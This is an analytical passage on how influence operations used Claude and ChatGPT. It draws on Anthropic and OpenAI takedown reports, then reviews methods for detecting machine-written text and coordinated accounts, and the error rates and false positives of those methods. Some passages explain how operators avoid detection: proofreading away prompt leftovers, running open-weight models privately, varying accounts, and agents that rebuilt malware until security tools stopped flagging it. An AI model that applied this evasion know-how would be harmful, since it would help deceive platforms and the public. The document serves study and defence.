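The categories are ranks, so being in Category 4 does not mean an operation reached twice as many people as one in Category 2. They also describe where a story spread and do not measure whether anyone believed it.

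### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used its Claude models for quite different tasks.

| Operation | What operators used Claude for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts and forged documents | 4 |
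| French advertising agency with clients of varying politics | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish company's election platform in Malaysia | Voter targeting, fake accounts, news and dossiers | 2 |
| Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not given |
| Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies | Plans, manuals, personas and multilingual posts | 3 |
| Supporters of the Awami League party in Bangladesh | Batches of invented news | 3 |
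| Network linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | Impersonation, profiling and posts | 2 |
| Political marketing in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| UAE-directed campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Reports, UN testimony and profiles of critics | 3 |

The writing step is the best documented. The French agency, LKM Company, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different readers. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but couldn't identify them. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible reaction.

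Some operators also profiled their audiences. An Istanbul-based company combined census and electoral data for all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and looked for divisions over race, religion and royalty. The MEK-linked network scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. It also had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved.

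That last case should worry people more than its Category 2 rating suggests. Conversations persuaded better than any other format in the experiments, and the activist's contacts already trusted him. The network also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological files on dozens of people. For someone in Iran, being on file as an opponent of the government could be more dangerous than being persuaded of anything. But conversations with one activist's contacts reach few people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether any of them changed their views.

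Measurement was much weaker. The Malaysian platform's dashboards counted likes and views that the platform itself had generated. Its users could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. If the operators had used those figures to guide their drafting, they would have learned nothing about Malaysian voters.

The Bangladeshi operation was highly automated but had no visible way of learning from its audience. A program requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The totals, at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, imply about a hundred batches. Another script queued the finished videos for YouTube well in advance, which left little room to adjust to viewers' reactions. The operator seems to have relied on his own idea of what villagers would believe.

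In the Central African case, the operators used a scoring system to judge the radio station's staff. Claude helped write the criteria, which the operators used to rate employees' articles and get recommendations on whom to keep and whom to fire. Anthropic found that the Iranian institutions also used Claude for office work, such as doctrine manuals and ministerial plans, including arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

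An older case came closer to a swarm. In 2025, Anthropic exposed a commercial influence service that ran more than 100 personas for its clients. The service used Claude to write the accounts' comments and to decide when they should like, share or reply to posts by real users. This is evidence of automated coordination, which is one part of the definition of a swarm, but not of testing messages on simulated readers or of accounts improving with experience.

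### Looking for the prediction step

None of the nine influence cases includes a simulated audience. The closest case in Anthropic's report is an espionage operation in Syria, which the company discusses as a surveillance case. An operator in China who spoke no Arabic was trying to recruit people with access to Uyghur armed units. The operator had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and check the deceptive messages for dialect, military vocabulary and the target's psychology.

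Here a model assessed a message before a real person saw it. But Claude acted as an adviser, not as the person who would receive the message, and Anthropic doesn't describe it ranking a large set of drafts. An operator who doesn't know the language needs this kind of check just to avoid sounding foreign. It is closer to proofreading than to testing messages on a simulated audience, although an operator could easily move from one to the other.

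Anthropic also describes Russian spies whose AI agents kept rebuilding malware until security products stopped flagging it. Automated revision has appeared in hacking first, perhaps because hackers can see whether a security product flags a file, while propagandists have no comparably clear way to tell whether voters have changed their minds.

### OpenAI's false fronts

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian operation called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines". Both worked through seemingly independent organisations or journalists and got material into real news outlets.

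Dark Clark is named after "Mia Clark", the invented head of the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did their research in good faith, not knowing that they worked for Russians. These recruits, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

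The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes one recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which came out during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

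According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's findings, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. The operators also discussed wages, hiring and firing, which is one reason OpenAI concluded that they controlled the centre.

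Those reports are a kind of feedback step, but an unreliable one. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". People who report to a boss have a reason to make every campaign look successful, so software that learned from such reports would learn which campaigns were easiest to present as successful.

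One of the operators' claims has some outside support. They wrote that in May 2026 they had posed as Lima's education authority and emailed schools from a fake address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The trick depended on a forged sender and an old national grievance, and anyone could have written the email without AI.

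The Iranian operators put more effort into the text. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors under seven false names. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", whose column warning Americans about the war appeared in a small Florida newspaper. Other articles under that name ran in Middle East Monitor and on Daily Kos, whose community section publishes posts without staff review.

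Nearly 100 articles, including republished ones, appeared under the seven invented journalists' names between July 2025 and October 2026. That is about one a month for each name, a pace a human freelancer could keep up. AI seems to have helped with fluency more than with volume. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

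The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the comments Category 2 and the articles Category 4, so the team got further with the same tools by pitching to editors than by posting comments in bulk. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports the same pattern across the campaigns OpenAI examined in this case. OpenAI also sees it in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years.

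This fits an earlier judgement by Ben Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator who devised the Breakout Scale. In a report by Michigan Public (2024), he said that AI helped operators produce more text and translate it better but didn't solve their main problem, distribution. Two years later, Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines had partly solved it by deceiving editors, officials and their own employees. OpenAI says the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

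Other operators use AI for similar office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one case in which accounts asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, extract usernames, format spreadsheets and write code to automate logins. This can make a campaign cheaper without making its messages more persuasive. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) also describes China-linked accounts using AI for tasks ranging from generating content to refining how an operation runs.

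### What Category 5 means

Dark Clark was the first operation disrupted by OpenAI that the company rated Category 5, and Johnson notes that few of its cases rise above 1 or 2. The rating reflects how far the operation's stories spread. The Polish politician's reaction fits the category's definition, and Johnson also points to fact-checks and official denials, which authorities tend to issue only once a rumour has spread widely.

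The same rating can go with quite different effects on opinion. Bolivia's denial may have reassured people who had heard the fake recording, or introduced the rumour to people who hadn't. A false story that every newspaper debunks can score higher than one that quietly convinces people in a small town. The Iranian articles were rated Category 4 because real outlets ran them, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments.

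The Central African operation also reached Category 4, because it broadcast every day on Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The station had an audience before anyone there used Claude, so the rating is a poor guide to what AI added, though AI may have let fewer people fill more airtime.

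Ratings can also be too low. In its overview of trends, Anthropic lists ghost-written testimony that someone delivered in a live session of the UN Human Rights Council. In its account of the UAE-directed campaign, Anthropic says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience, and rates the campaign Category 3. Influencing a few diplomats might matter more than reaching thousands of people on X, but a scale that measures public spread would barely count it.

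A few days before OpenAI published its report, Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, accepted in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but wrote that their effect on public opinion remains in question. Dark Clark doesn't change that assessment. OpenAI showed that the operation got attention from the press and officials, but nobody has measured what ordinary Peruvians or Bolivians came to believe.

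### What never reaches a takedown report

Investigators can describe only the operations they find, and careless ones are easier to find. In a hypothetical example, 90 careless and 10 skilled operations are running. If investigators find half of the careless operations and a tenth of the skilled ones, they will know of 45 careless operations and 1 skilled one. Skilled operations would then be 10% of the total but only about 2% of known cases, so takedown reports would make them seem rarer than they are.

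The choice of which cases to publish creates the opposite distortion. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse, so a reader could overestimate how inventive the average operator is, even while the best operators stay hidden. Correcting for both distortions would require knowing how many operations investigators missed and how many routine ones they left out.

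Takedowns also affect the campaign results that companies report. Anthropic often sees a campaign while its operators are still planning and drafting, because those tasks leave signals its systems can detect. It cut off LKM Company before the fake news sites had built a real audience. The sites' low reach is a good sign for the defence, but we can't infer from it how many readers they would have had after another year.

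Each AI supplier can see only how its own models are used, and Anthropic loses sight of an operation once the content is published. Its investigators needed a tip from All Eyes on Wagner to find the Central African account and one from OpenAI to find the Kenyan one. They linked the Central African operator to Politology, an organisation that grew out of Wagner's influence work. OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to the same organisation. If both are right, Politology was using two American companies' models on two continents, and neither company could have seen the whole effort from its own records.

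The prediction step is especially easy to miss. An operator who asks a model to compare two slogans from the point of view of a 50-year-old farmer looks much like a market researcher. If the model is open-weight, the operator can also run it on its own computers, where no supplier sees the prompts. GoLaxy could do this with DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model connected with its platform.

Still, the absence of simulated audiences from Anthropic's nine cases suggests that the practice was rare among the operators the company caught. Its investigators could read instructions for writing, profiling, staffing and publishing, often in great detail. If operators had commonly used Claude to test messages on simulated voters, the investigators would probably have found at least one example. The cases are much weaker evidence about operators who run their own models.

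Fear of influence operations can also distort assessments of their impact. In a Lawfare podcast, Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, describes a feedback loop that starts from this collective fear and mentions Russian contractors among the players. A contractor whose work alarms Western journalists can show the coverage to a client as proof of success, even if the campaign persuaded nobody. Investigators who publish an operator's claims of impact without checking them may help it win the next contract.

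## Detecting machine-written text and coordinated accounts

AI companies can read what an operator typed into their models. Platforms and outside researchers usually have only what the operator published, so they look for signs that a machine wrote it or that seemingly separate accounts are coordinated. No detector can reliably tell whether a machine wrote a single short post. Detectors do much better with many posts from one account, and they can find coordinated accounts that behave alike. But real people vastly outnumber covert accounts, so even an accurate detector can flag more real people than covert accounts.

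### Single texts

Two kinds of detector look for machine-written text without relying on a watermark. The first is a trained classifier. Researchers collect texts that they know people wrote and texts that they know a language model wrote, and software adjusts the classifier's internal weights until the machine-written texts get higher scores. The user then picks a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as machine-written. The second kind needs no training examples. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do.

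On longer texts, the best commercial detectors make few mistakes. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human-written texts and 200 texts from recent models, and neither made an error. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them. The makers advertise much lower error rates than that. Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, and GPTZero claims to wrongly flag only 0.08% of human texts (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026).

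Other comparisons are less favourable. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors and gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982 and GPTZero 0.909. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which only Pangram had labelled as AI. Nobody knew whether AI had written the articles, so the test can't show which detector was wrong.

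Error rates also depend on what counts as a positive result. Essays written before ChatGPT's release are a good test, because a detector that labels one as AI is almost certainly wrong. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely made this mistake. But also counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts as positives raised its false positive rate about tenfold.

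### Why short posts defeat classifiers

Each word gives a detector only a little evidence, so a short post may not contain enough to classify it. For example, a person or a machine could have written "Great, another road closure". Many researchers therefore ignore short texts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, considered only texts of at least 250 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 190 English words, and counted a text as machine-written only if the detector's score exceeded 0.99. These precautions make sense for estimating how common AI text is, but they exclude most of what a covert account would post.

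In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on short posts. They had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. For each of 73,521 real messages, the models wrote replies that the same user might have posted at the same point in the discussion. The researchers then trained classifiers on most of the data and tested them on users they had left out of the training data.

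They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Length of post | Binoculars (no training examples) | Best classifier trained on the imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 characters | 0.615 | 0.920 |
| 50 to 150 characters | 0.671 | 0.976 |
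| Over 150 characters | 0.780 | 0.990 |

The trained classifier had an AUC of 0.969 across all lengths on text from models it had been trained to detect. Its AUC fell to 0.714 on Fox8-23, a collection of posts from real Twitter bots and people. Classifiers that other teams had trained did even worse on Fox8-23. One scored 0.999 on data like its training data but 0.620 on the real bots.

Even the real bots were easy to detect. Researchers had found them because they posted messages that gave them away, and the models behind them are now several years old. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that do well on Fox8-23 may do worse against more advanced bots. Consistent with this, the larger of their two models wrote text that was harder to detect.

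### Many posts from one account

Averaging the scores of all of a user's messages raised the best classifier's AUC on the real bots from 0.720 to 0.989. With only 20 messages per user, the AUC was about 0.97.

A simple model shows why. If the scores of human and machine-written posts follow normal distributions with the same spread, and each post gives independent evidence, averaging $n$ posts changes the AUC to

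$$\text{AUC}_n = \Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.72 for one post, 20 posts should give 0.995. The measured value was lower, probably because one person's posts share habits of style. If somebody writes unusually tidy prose, reading 20 of their posts repeats the mistake instead of correcting it.

When posts are too short to judge alone, researchers already pool several from the same author. *PILOT* (2025), a system that lets people design their own social media feeds, includes a detector that needs at least 64 tokens, so it combines each author's recent posts. It does not classify authors who have written too little, which would exclude new accounts and those that mostly like and repost.

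A high score is also not evidence of motive. Someone might use a chatbot to translate their own opinion into English, and a paid propagandist might write without one. To find influence operations, platforms need evidence about how posts relate to one another.

### Streams of posts

Researchers can also combine detector scores across many accounts. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, published in *PLOS ONE* in November, uses this approach to look for small campaigns. Grimme planted GPT-written messages in streams of real posts, so it was known which messages were artificial. RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often retrain to classify text, was the strongest detector in the comparison. Combining the scores for individual messages by user, time window and topic revealed clear patterns of small campaigns in the planted scenarios.

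Even a mediocre classifier can help detect a burst of machine-written messages, as an invented example shows. Suppose people post 1,000 messages about a topic in an hour, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them. It will usually flag between about 36 and 64. If a campaign adds 100 machine-written messages and the classifier recognises 60% of them, the total rises to around 110. An analyst can be confident that something unusual happened in that hour, even though almost half the flagged messages came from real people. If the campaign had added only ten messages, the six extra flags would have been within the normal variation.

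An earlier study from Grimme's university, *Lost in Transformation*, similarly concluded that unreliable classifiers could still reveal a campaign if it spread a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

Grimme also applied the method to real posts about the 2024 US presidential election. The method flagged more and more posts as machine-written, and it found signs of coordination when it grouped posts by author, by period and by new topic. The increase is more informative than the amount, because a steady rate of false positives would inflate every period's figure without producing a rise. But nobody knows which of these posts were actually machine-written. People who polished their own opinions with a chatbot would also have raised the count, and many of them would have written about the same news on the same day, which could look like coordination. The result is reasonable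 evidence that machine-written political posts became more common, and weaker evidence that campaigns were responsible.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found little sign of such growth. Its detector gave posts and comments from 2024–25 almost the same scores as those from 2021–22, but it did not reliably recognise machine-written comments, so it could have missed an increase in them.

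### A finished campaign

Investigators can find evidence in a campaign's whole output that a single post would rarely contain. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news websites with 2,385 French press articles written by human journalists in the same period. The French government agency VIGINUM and the security researchers at Insikt Group had linked the sites to Storm-1516, the Russian operation mentioned earlier.

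The operators left traces of their instructions in at least one article on 50 of the 84 websites. Comments about the writing task appeared in 115 articles, claims to an identity such as an expert with decades of experience in 81, and stray pieces of English in 42. Together these make up 9% of the articles.

One article included a ten-point checklist of whether the text followed the operator's instructions. The instructions were to rewrite an existing article in French, leave out references to other media, condemn President Macron and Ukraine's leaders, and speak well of Vladimir Putin. In the other articles, about 11% of sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles, as one would expect if the model had removed the original sources there as well.

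Repetition provided more evidence. Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared over half of their sentences with another article, even after the researchers removed exact duplicates. The figure for the newspapers was 2.5%.

The counts of leftovers are approximate, because Icard and colleagues used a language model to find them and did not check its accuracy against human judgements. Some of the stray English, such as an invitation to subscribe by email, could also have come from ordinary website software, though this is a much less likely explanation for the checklist.

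The team also tried to identify the model. Insikt Group had concluded that the operators ran versions of Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model, on their own machines. To test this, Icard and colleagues relied on a tendency of language models to change machine-written text less than human text when someone asks for a rewrite. They measured the similarity between an original $t_1$ and its rewrite $t_2$ as

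$$1 - \frac{\text{lev}(t_1,t_2)}{\max(|t_1|,|t_2|)}$$

where $\text{lev}$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other, and the vertical bars give the length of each text. Changing "vote" to "voted" takes one edit, and the longer word has five letters, so the similarity is 0.8.

All three suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles, as Insikt Group's theory predicted. But Mistral and Zephyr, a model based on Mistral, did too, and Mistral showed the largest difference. A Qwen model showed no significant difference, and Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more than the articles. The test supports the theory that Llama 3 was used but doesn't rule out Mistral.

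This test is too weak to use on a single article, because whether a text was propaganda or journalism explained only about 2% of the variation in similarity. The propaganda and journalism also differed in more than authorship, and formulaic prose might need less rewriting whoever wrote it. The method can compare only the models that investigators think to include, and each model took an average of 95.5 hours of processing on a graphics chip.

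Forensic work like this helps to establish who did what, but it often comes late. All 84 sites had closed by the time the study appeared. Such work also depends on careless operators. An operator who proofreads can remove the leftovers, so their absence is no evidence that people wrote the articles.

### Finding coordinated accounts, step by step

Coordination detection compares how accounts behave, so it can work whether a machine or a person writes their posts.

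Investigators start by choosing a behaviour to compare across accounts. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compares the posts that accounts repost, the hashtags they use and the web pages they link to. Other investigators compare wording, images or posting times.

They then measure how similar each pair of accounts is. Sharing an obscure link is stronger evidence of a connection than sharing one that half the country has posted, so Silva and his co-authors gave rare items more weight. If $n_j$ of $N$ accounts used item $j$, its weight is

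$$w_j = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

Among 1,000 accounts, a link that 10 of them posted gets a weight of 4.6, and a link that 500 posted gets 1.1. Each account gets a list of numbers, one per item. Each number is how many times the account used the item, multiplied by the item's weight. The similarity between two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 if the accounts share no items and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

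The next step is to work out how similar the accounts would be if they were independent. Very active accounts overlap a lot by chance, simply because they share so much. Silva and colleagues built a comparison from random data in which each account stayed as active as before and each item stayed about as popular, but the links between accounts and items were random. They drew 100,000 random similarities for each combination of activity levels. If $\beta$ of these were at least as high as the real similarity, the pair's p-value was

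$$p = \frac{1+\beta}{1+100{,}000}$$

In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the random similarities were that high for the less active pair, compared with over 90% for the more active pair. A detector with a fixed similarity threshold would have treated the two pairs alike, although only the less active pair was suspicious.

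Finally, investigators look for groups of accounts, usually by joining the connections that are unlikely to be due to chance into a network and searching it for tight clusters. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) linked accounts that posted at the same times and found four clusters in one month's data, one of which seemed to be promoting financial content. Silva and colleagues instead ranked individual accounts by combining each account's p-values across all three behaviours and all its partners.

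### How well it works

Detection accuracy varies widely from one operation to another. Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations that Twitter had exposed, along with ordinary accounts that discussed similar topics. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. It separated a Venezuelan operation from ordinary users almost perfectly and scored 0.97 on the Cuban one. On one Iranian operation it scored 0.34, which means it generally rated ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's.

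These figures leave out accounts with too little activity to compare. Only about half of the operations' 9,822 accounts were active enough to include, and in another Iranian operation just 227 of 2,519 were. A real investigation would need another way to find the rest.

The 1,140 bots in the Fox8-23 collection belonged to one network that used ChatGPT to write posts, some of them promoting cryptocurrency scams. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) compared four detection methods on this network and on 32 human-directed or mixed information operations. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that the detector finds.

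| Behaviour compared | ChatGPT bot network | Average of 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Posting at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Using the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Changes in an account's behaviour over time | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Using a language model did not hide the bot network. Its accounts wrote fresh text, but reposting the same material on similar schedules exposed them. The same two methods, based on reposts and hashtags, did much worse on the 32 operations. Half the accounts in each of those tests belonged to the operation, so flagging every account would have scored 0.67, higher than either method's average.

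The fourth method, Ariyarathne and colleagues' own, records an account's actions as a string of symbols, cuts the string into sessions wherever the account pauses, and measures how much each session differs from the previous one. Accounts in the same operation tended to change in similar ways. The method scored 0.97 even on an operation labelled Iran 6, the same label as the operation on which Silva and colleagues' method failed. But before it classified each account, it was trained on the operation's other known accounts, an important advantage that investigators facing a new campaign do not have.

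*TRACE-Bot* (2026), which combines profile information, posts and behaviour, reports even higher accuracy, up to 98.46%, in detecting bots that use language models. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) explains that such scores often don't last because benchmarks usually compare bots with randomly chosen users, most of whom are easy to distinguish from bots. A fairer test would compare bots with genuine people who post as often, using a detector trained on one election and tested on a later one.

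On real platforms, investigators usually combine several clues. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) linked 26 channels by their near-identical videos, similar names and matching schedules. Eight stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of European public broadcasters and found that Iran attracted more coordinated inauthentic activity than any other topic. The cases range from political campaigns to commercial spam, so the total doesn't measure political influence.

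Nearly every account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is automated. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that 3,734 of its 27,270 agents (13.7%) showed at least one sign of coordination, such as duplicate posts or activity at the same times. Only 20 showed three or more signs. Unrelated agents could easily run on similar schedules, so the smaller group is probably a better guide to which agents shared an operator.

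### Why varied accounts are harder to find

Older campaigns were easy to detect partly because the people running the accounts didn't care about the cause. According to *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, hired commenters have little reason to invent distinctive characters or vary their behaviour, and supervisors can't check everything they do, so campaigns in very different countries left similar traces. This explanation applies less to campaigns that use language models, which can produce distinct wording for every account with almost no effort.

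Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors on campaigns they had planted in real Telegram data. Detectors for identical text, shared links and simultaneous posting each worked very well when a campaign showed the behavior they were built to detect, but no better than chance when it didn't. A detector that compared meanings caught the high-volume campaigns even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

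The detector had trouble with quieter campaigns. In the two hardest cases, it ranked the few ordinary channels that most resembled one another as more suspicious than the campaign's channels, even though its AUC was still 0.94 and 0.87. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, and usually none in the harder case.

An AI swarm could be even harder to detect if its accounts adapted to responses and took on different jobs. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) suggests looking for signs of organisation such as a division of labour, repeated interaction between the same accounts, and simultaneous changes in how they frame an issue. It also recommends testing detectors separately in each language and dialect, with the help of local speakers. Nobody has shown that these proposals would catch a real swarm.

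However, a campaign can't remove every connection between its accounts. The accounts have to promote the same cause often enough for people to notice, and platforms have information that outside researchers lack, such as login records. The planted campaigns show a trade-off for the operator, because those that were hardest to detect also published the fewest messages.

### A million accounts

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are false. A detector flags 90% of the false accounts and 1% of the real ones. That is 4,500 false accounts and 9,950 real ones, so only about 31% of the flagged accounts are false.

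In general, if a share $\pi$ of accounts is false, and the detector flags a share $r$ of false accounts and a share $f$ of real ones, then the share of flagged accounts that are false is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The false positive rate matters most, because it applies to almost everybody.

| Real accounts wrongly flagged | False accounts flagged | Real accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
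|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
| 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when so few accounts are bots. A detector that never flagged anyone would correctly classify 99.5% of the accounts on this platform, a higher figure than *TRACE-Bot*'s 98.46%. Tests with equal numbers of bots and people, like those on the ChatGPT network, also make a detector's flags look far more reliable than they would be in practice.

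Running a second detector on the 14,450 flagged accounts can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 4,050 false accounts and about 100 real ones would remain flagged, so nearly 98% of the flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, a detector of shared links and a detector of shared wording are both likely to flag a real retired activist who reposts the same party's material all day.

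Human reviewers can look for such reasons, but at ten minutes per account, one person working full-time would need about 60 weeks to review the original 14,450.

### Real people who look coordinated

If a council announces the closure of a school, hundreds of parents might share the same petition, use the same hashtag and paste the same paragraph from a parents' group within an hour. A detector based on shared links, identical text or simultaneous posting would correctly identify the parents as coordinated, but it could also lead a platform to punish them for it.

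*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) separates three questions that detection can confuse: whether accounts coordinate, whether they are authentic, and whether they do harm. Activists may coordinate under their own names, and a person with one fake account may deceive people without coordinating with anyone. According to the paper, researchers have had good results in finding coordination but only limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones.

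Viral trends, memes and a shared identity can also make many accounts act alike without any planning, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out. Silva and colleagues' comparison with chance doesn't solve this problem, because it allows for how active people are and how popular each item is, but not for their interests, their communities or the timing of events. Parents at the same school would share more of the same items than random users do, so they could still look suspicious after the comparison.

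The mistakes also fall more heavily on some political groups. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the threshold low enough to catch 80% of the channels in their hardest planted campaign. At that threshold, the detector that compared meanings wrongly flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels overall. It flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. By contrast, a detector that compared wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the first two weeks of the war between Israel and Iran.

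Some of these groups were small. The 62.5% figure for Israeli channels, for example, represents five of eight. Still, the pattern has a plausible cause, because channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat one another resemble a campaign. If a platform automatically removed such channels during a war, it would silence one side's ordinary supporters more than the other's.

A wrongly flagged person can lose an account, an audience or a small business's main source of customers, and may never learn what triggered the decision. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that platforms shouldn't use their detector for automatic bans and that a human should review any punishment. A platform could also match its response to the strength of the evidence. For instance, wrongly asking an account to verify itself does less damage than wrongly deleting it, though verification would still be risky for a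 dissident who depends on a pseudonym.

False accusations that people are bots can spread without any detection software. After strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, viral posts claimed that the "Russian bots" supporting Germany's AfD, the American MAGA movement and Britain's Reform UK had fallen silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. The supposed silence was therefore no evidence that these supporters were bots, though the finding doesn't prove that every account in those communities is genuine. Careless claims like these give people an excuse to dismiss opponents instead of answering them.

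### Tests that happen before publication

None of these methods can show whether an operator tested a message on a simulated audience before posting it. Testing affects which draft the operator publishes, but not who or what wrote it. If a model writes 100 drafts and the operator uses a simulated audience to pick one, there is no reason to expect a text classifier to score that draft differently from the other 99. Coordination detectors compare accounts' public activity, which doesn't include the rejected drafts.

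Live testing is easier to notice because an operator has to publish the weaker versions too, then promote the ones that did best. A simulated audience could replace or at least shorten that stage. The campaign would then publish fewer messages, and the Telegram detectors performed worst when there were few messages.

If a campaign chose all its messages by testing them on one simulated audience, the messages in a large archive might share features that scored well in those tests, such as a particular emotional tone. But a human editor with strong preferences, or a team that copied its most popular posts, would produce the same pattern.

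An accidental disclosure like the one on the French websites would be better evidence. The checklist published there showed what the operators wanted the model to write, but none of its ten points concerned testing or readers' reactions. Unless an operator accidentally publishes the results of a simulated test, investigators would need the operator's own files or the records of the company whose model simulated the audience.

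## Watermarks, content credentials and proof of personhood

Detectors mostly rely on traces that operators leave by accident. AI companies, camera makers and platforms can also deliberately attach evidence to a text, a file or an account. The table lists the claims this evidence can support.

| Claim | Tool | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model helped to write this text | Watermark | Who used the model, and why |
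| This file has a known history | Content credentials | Whether the file gives a true picture of events |
| A real person holds this account | Personhood credential | Who writes the posts, and who pays for them |

### A secret half of the vocabulary

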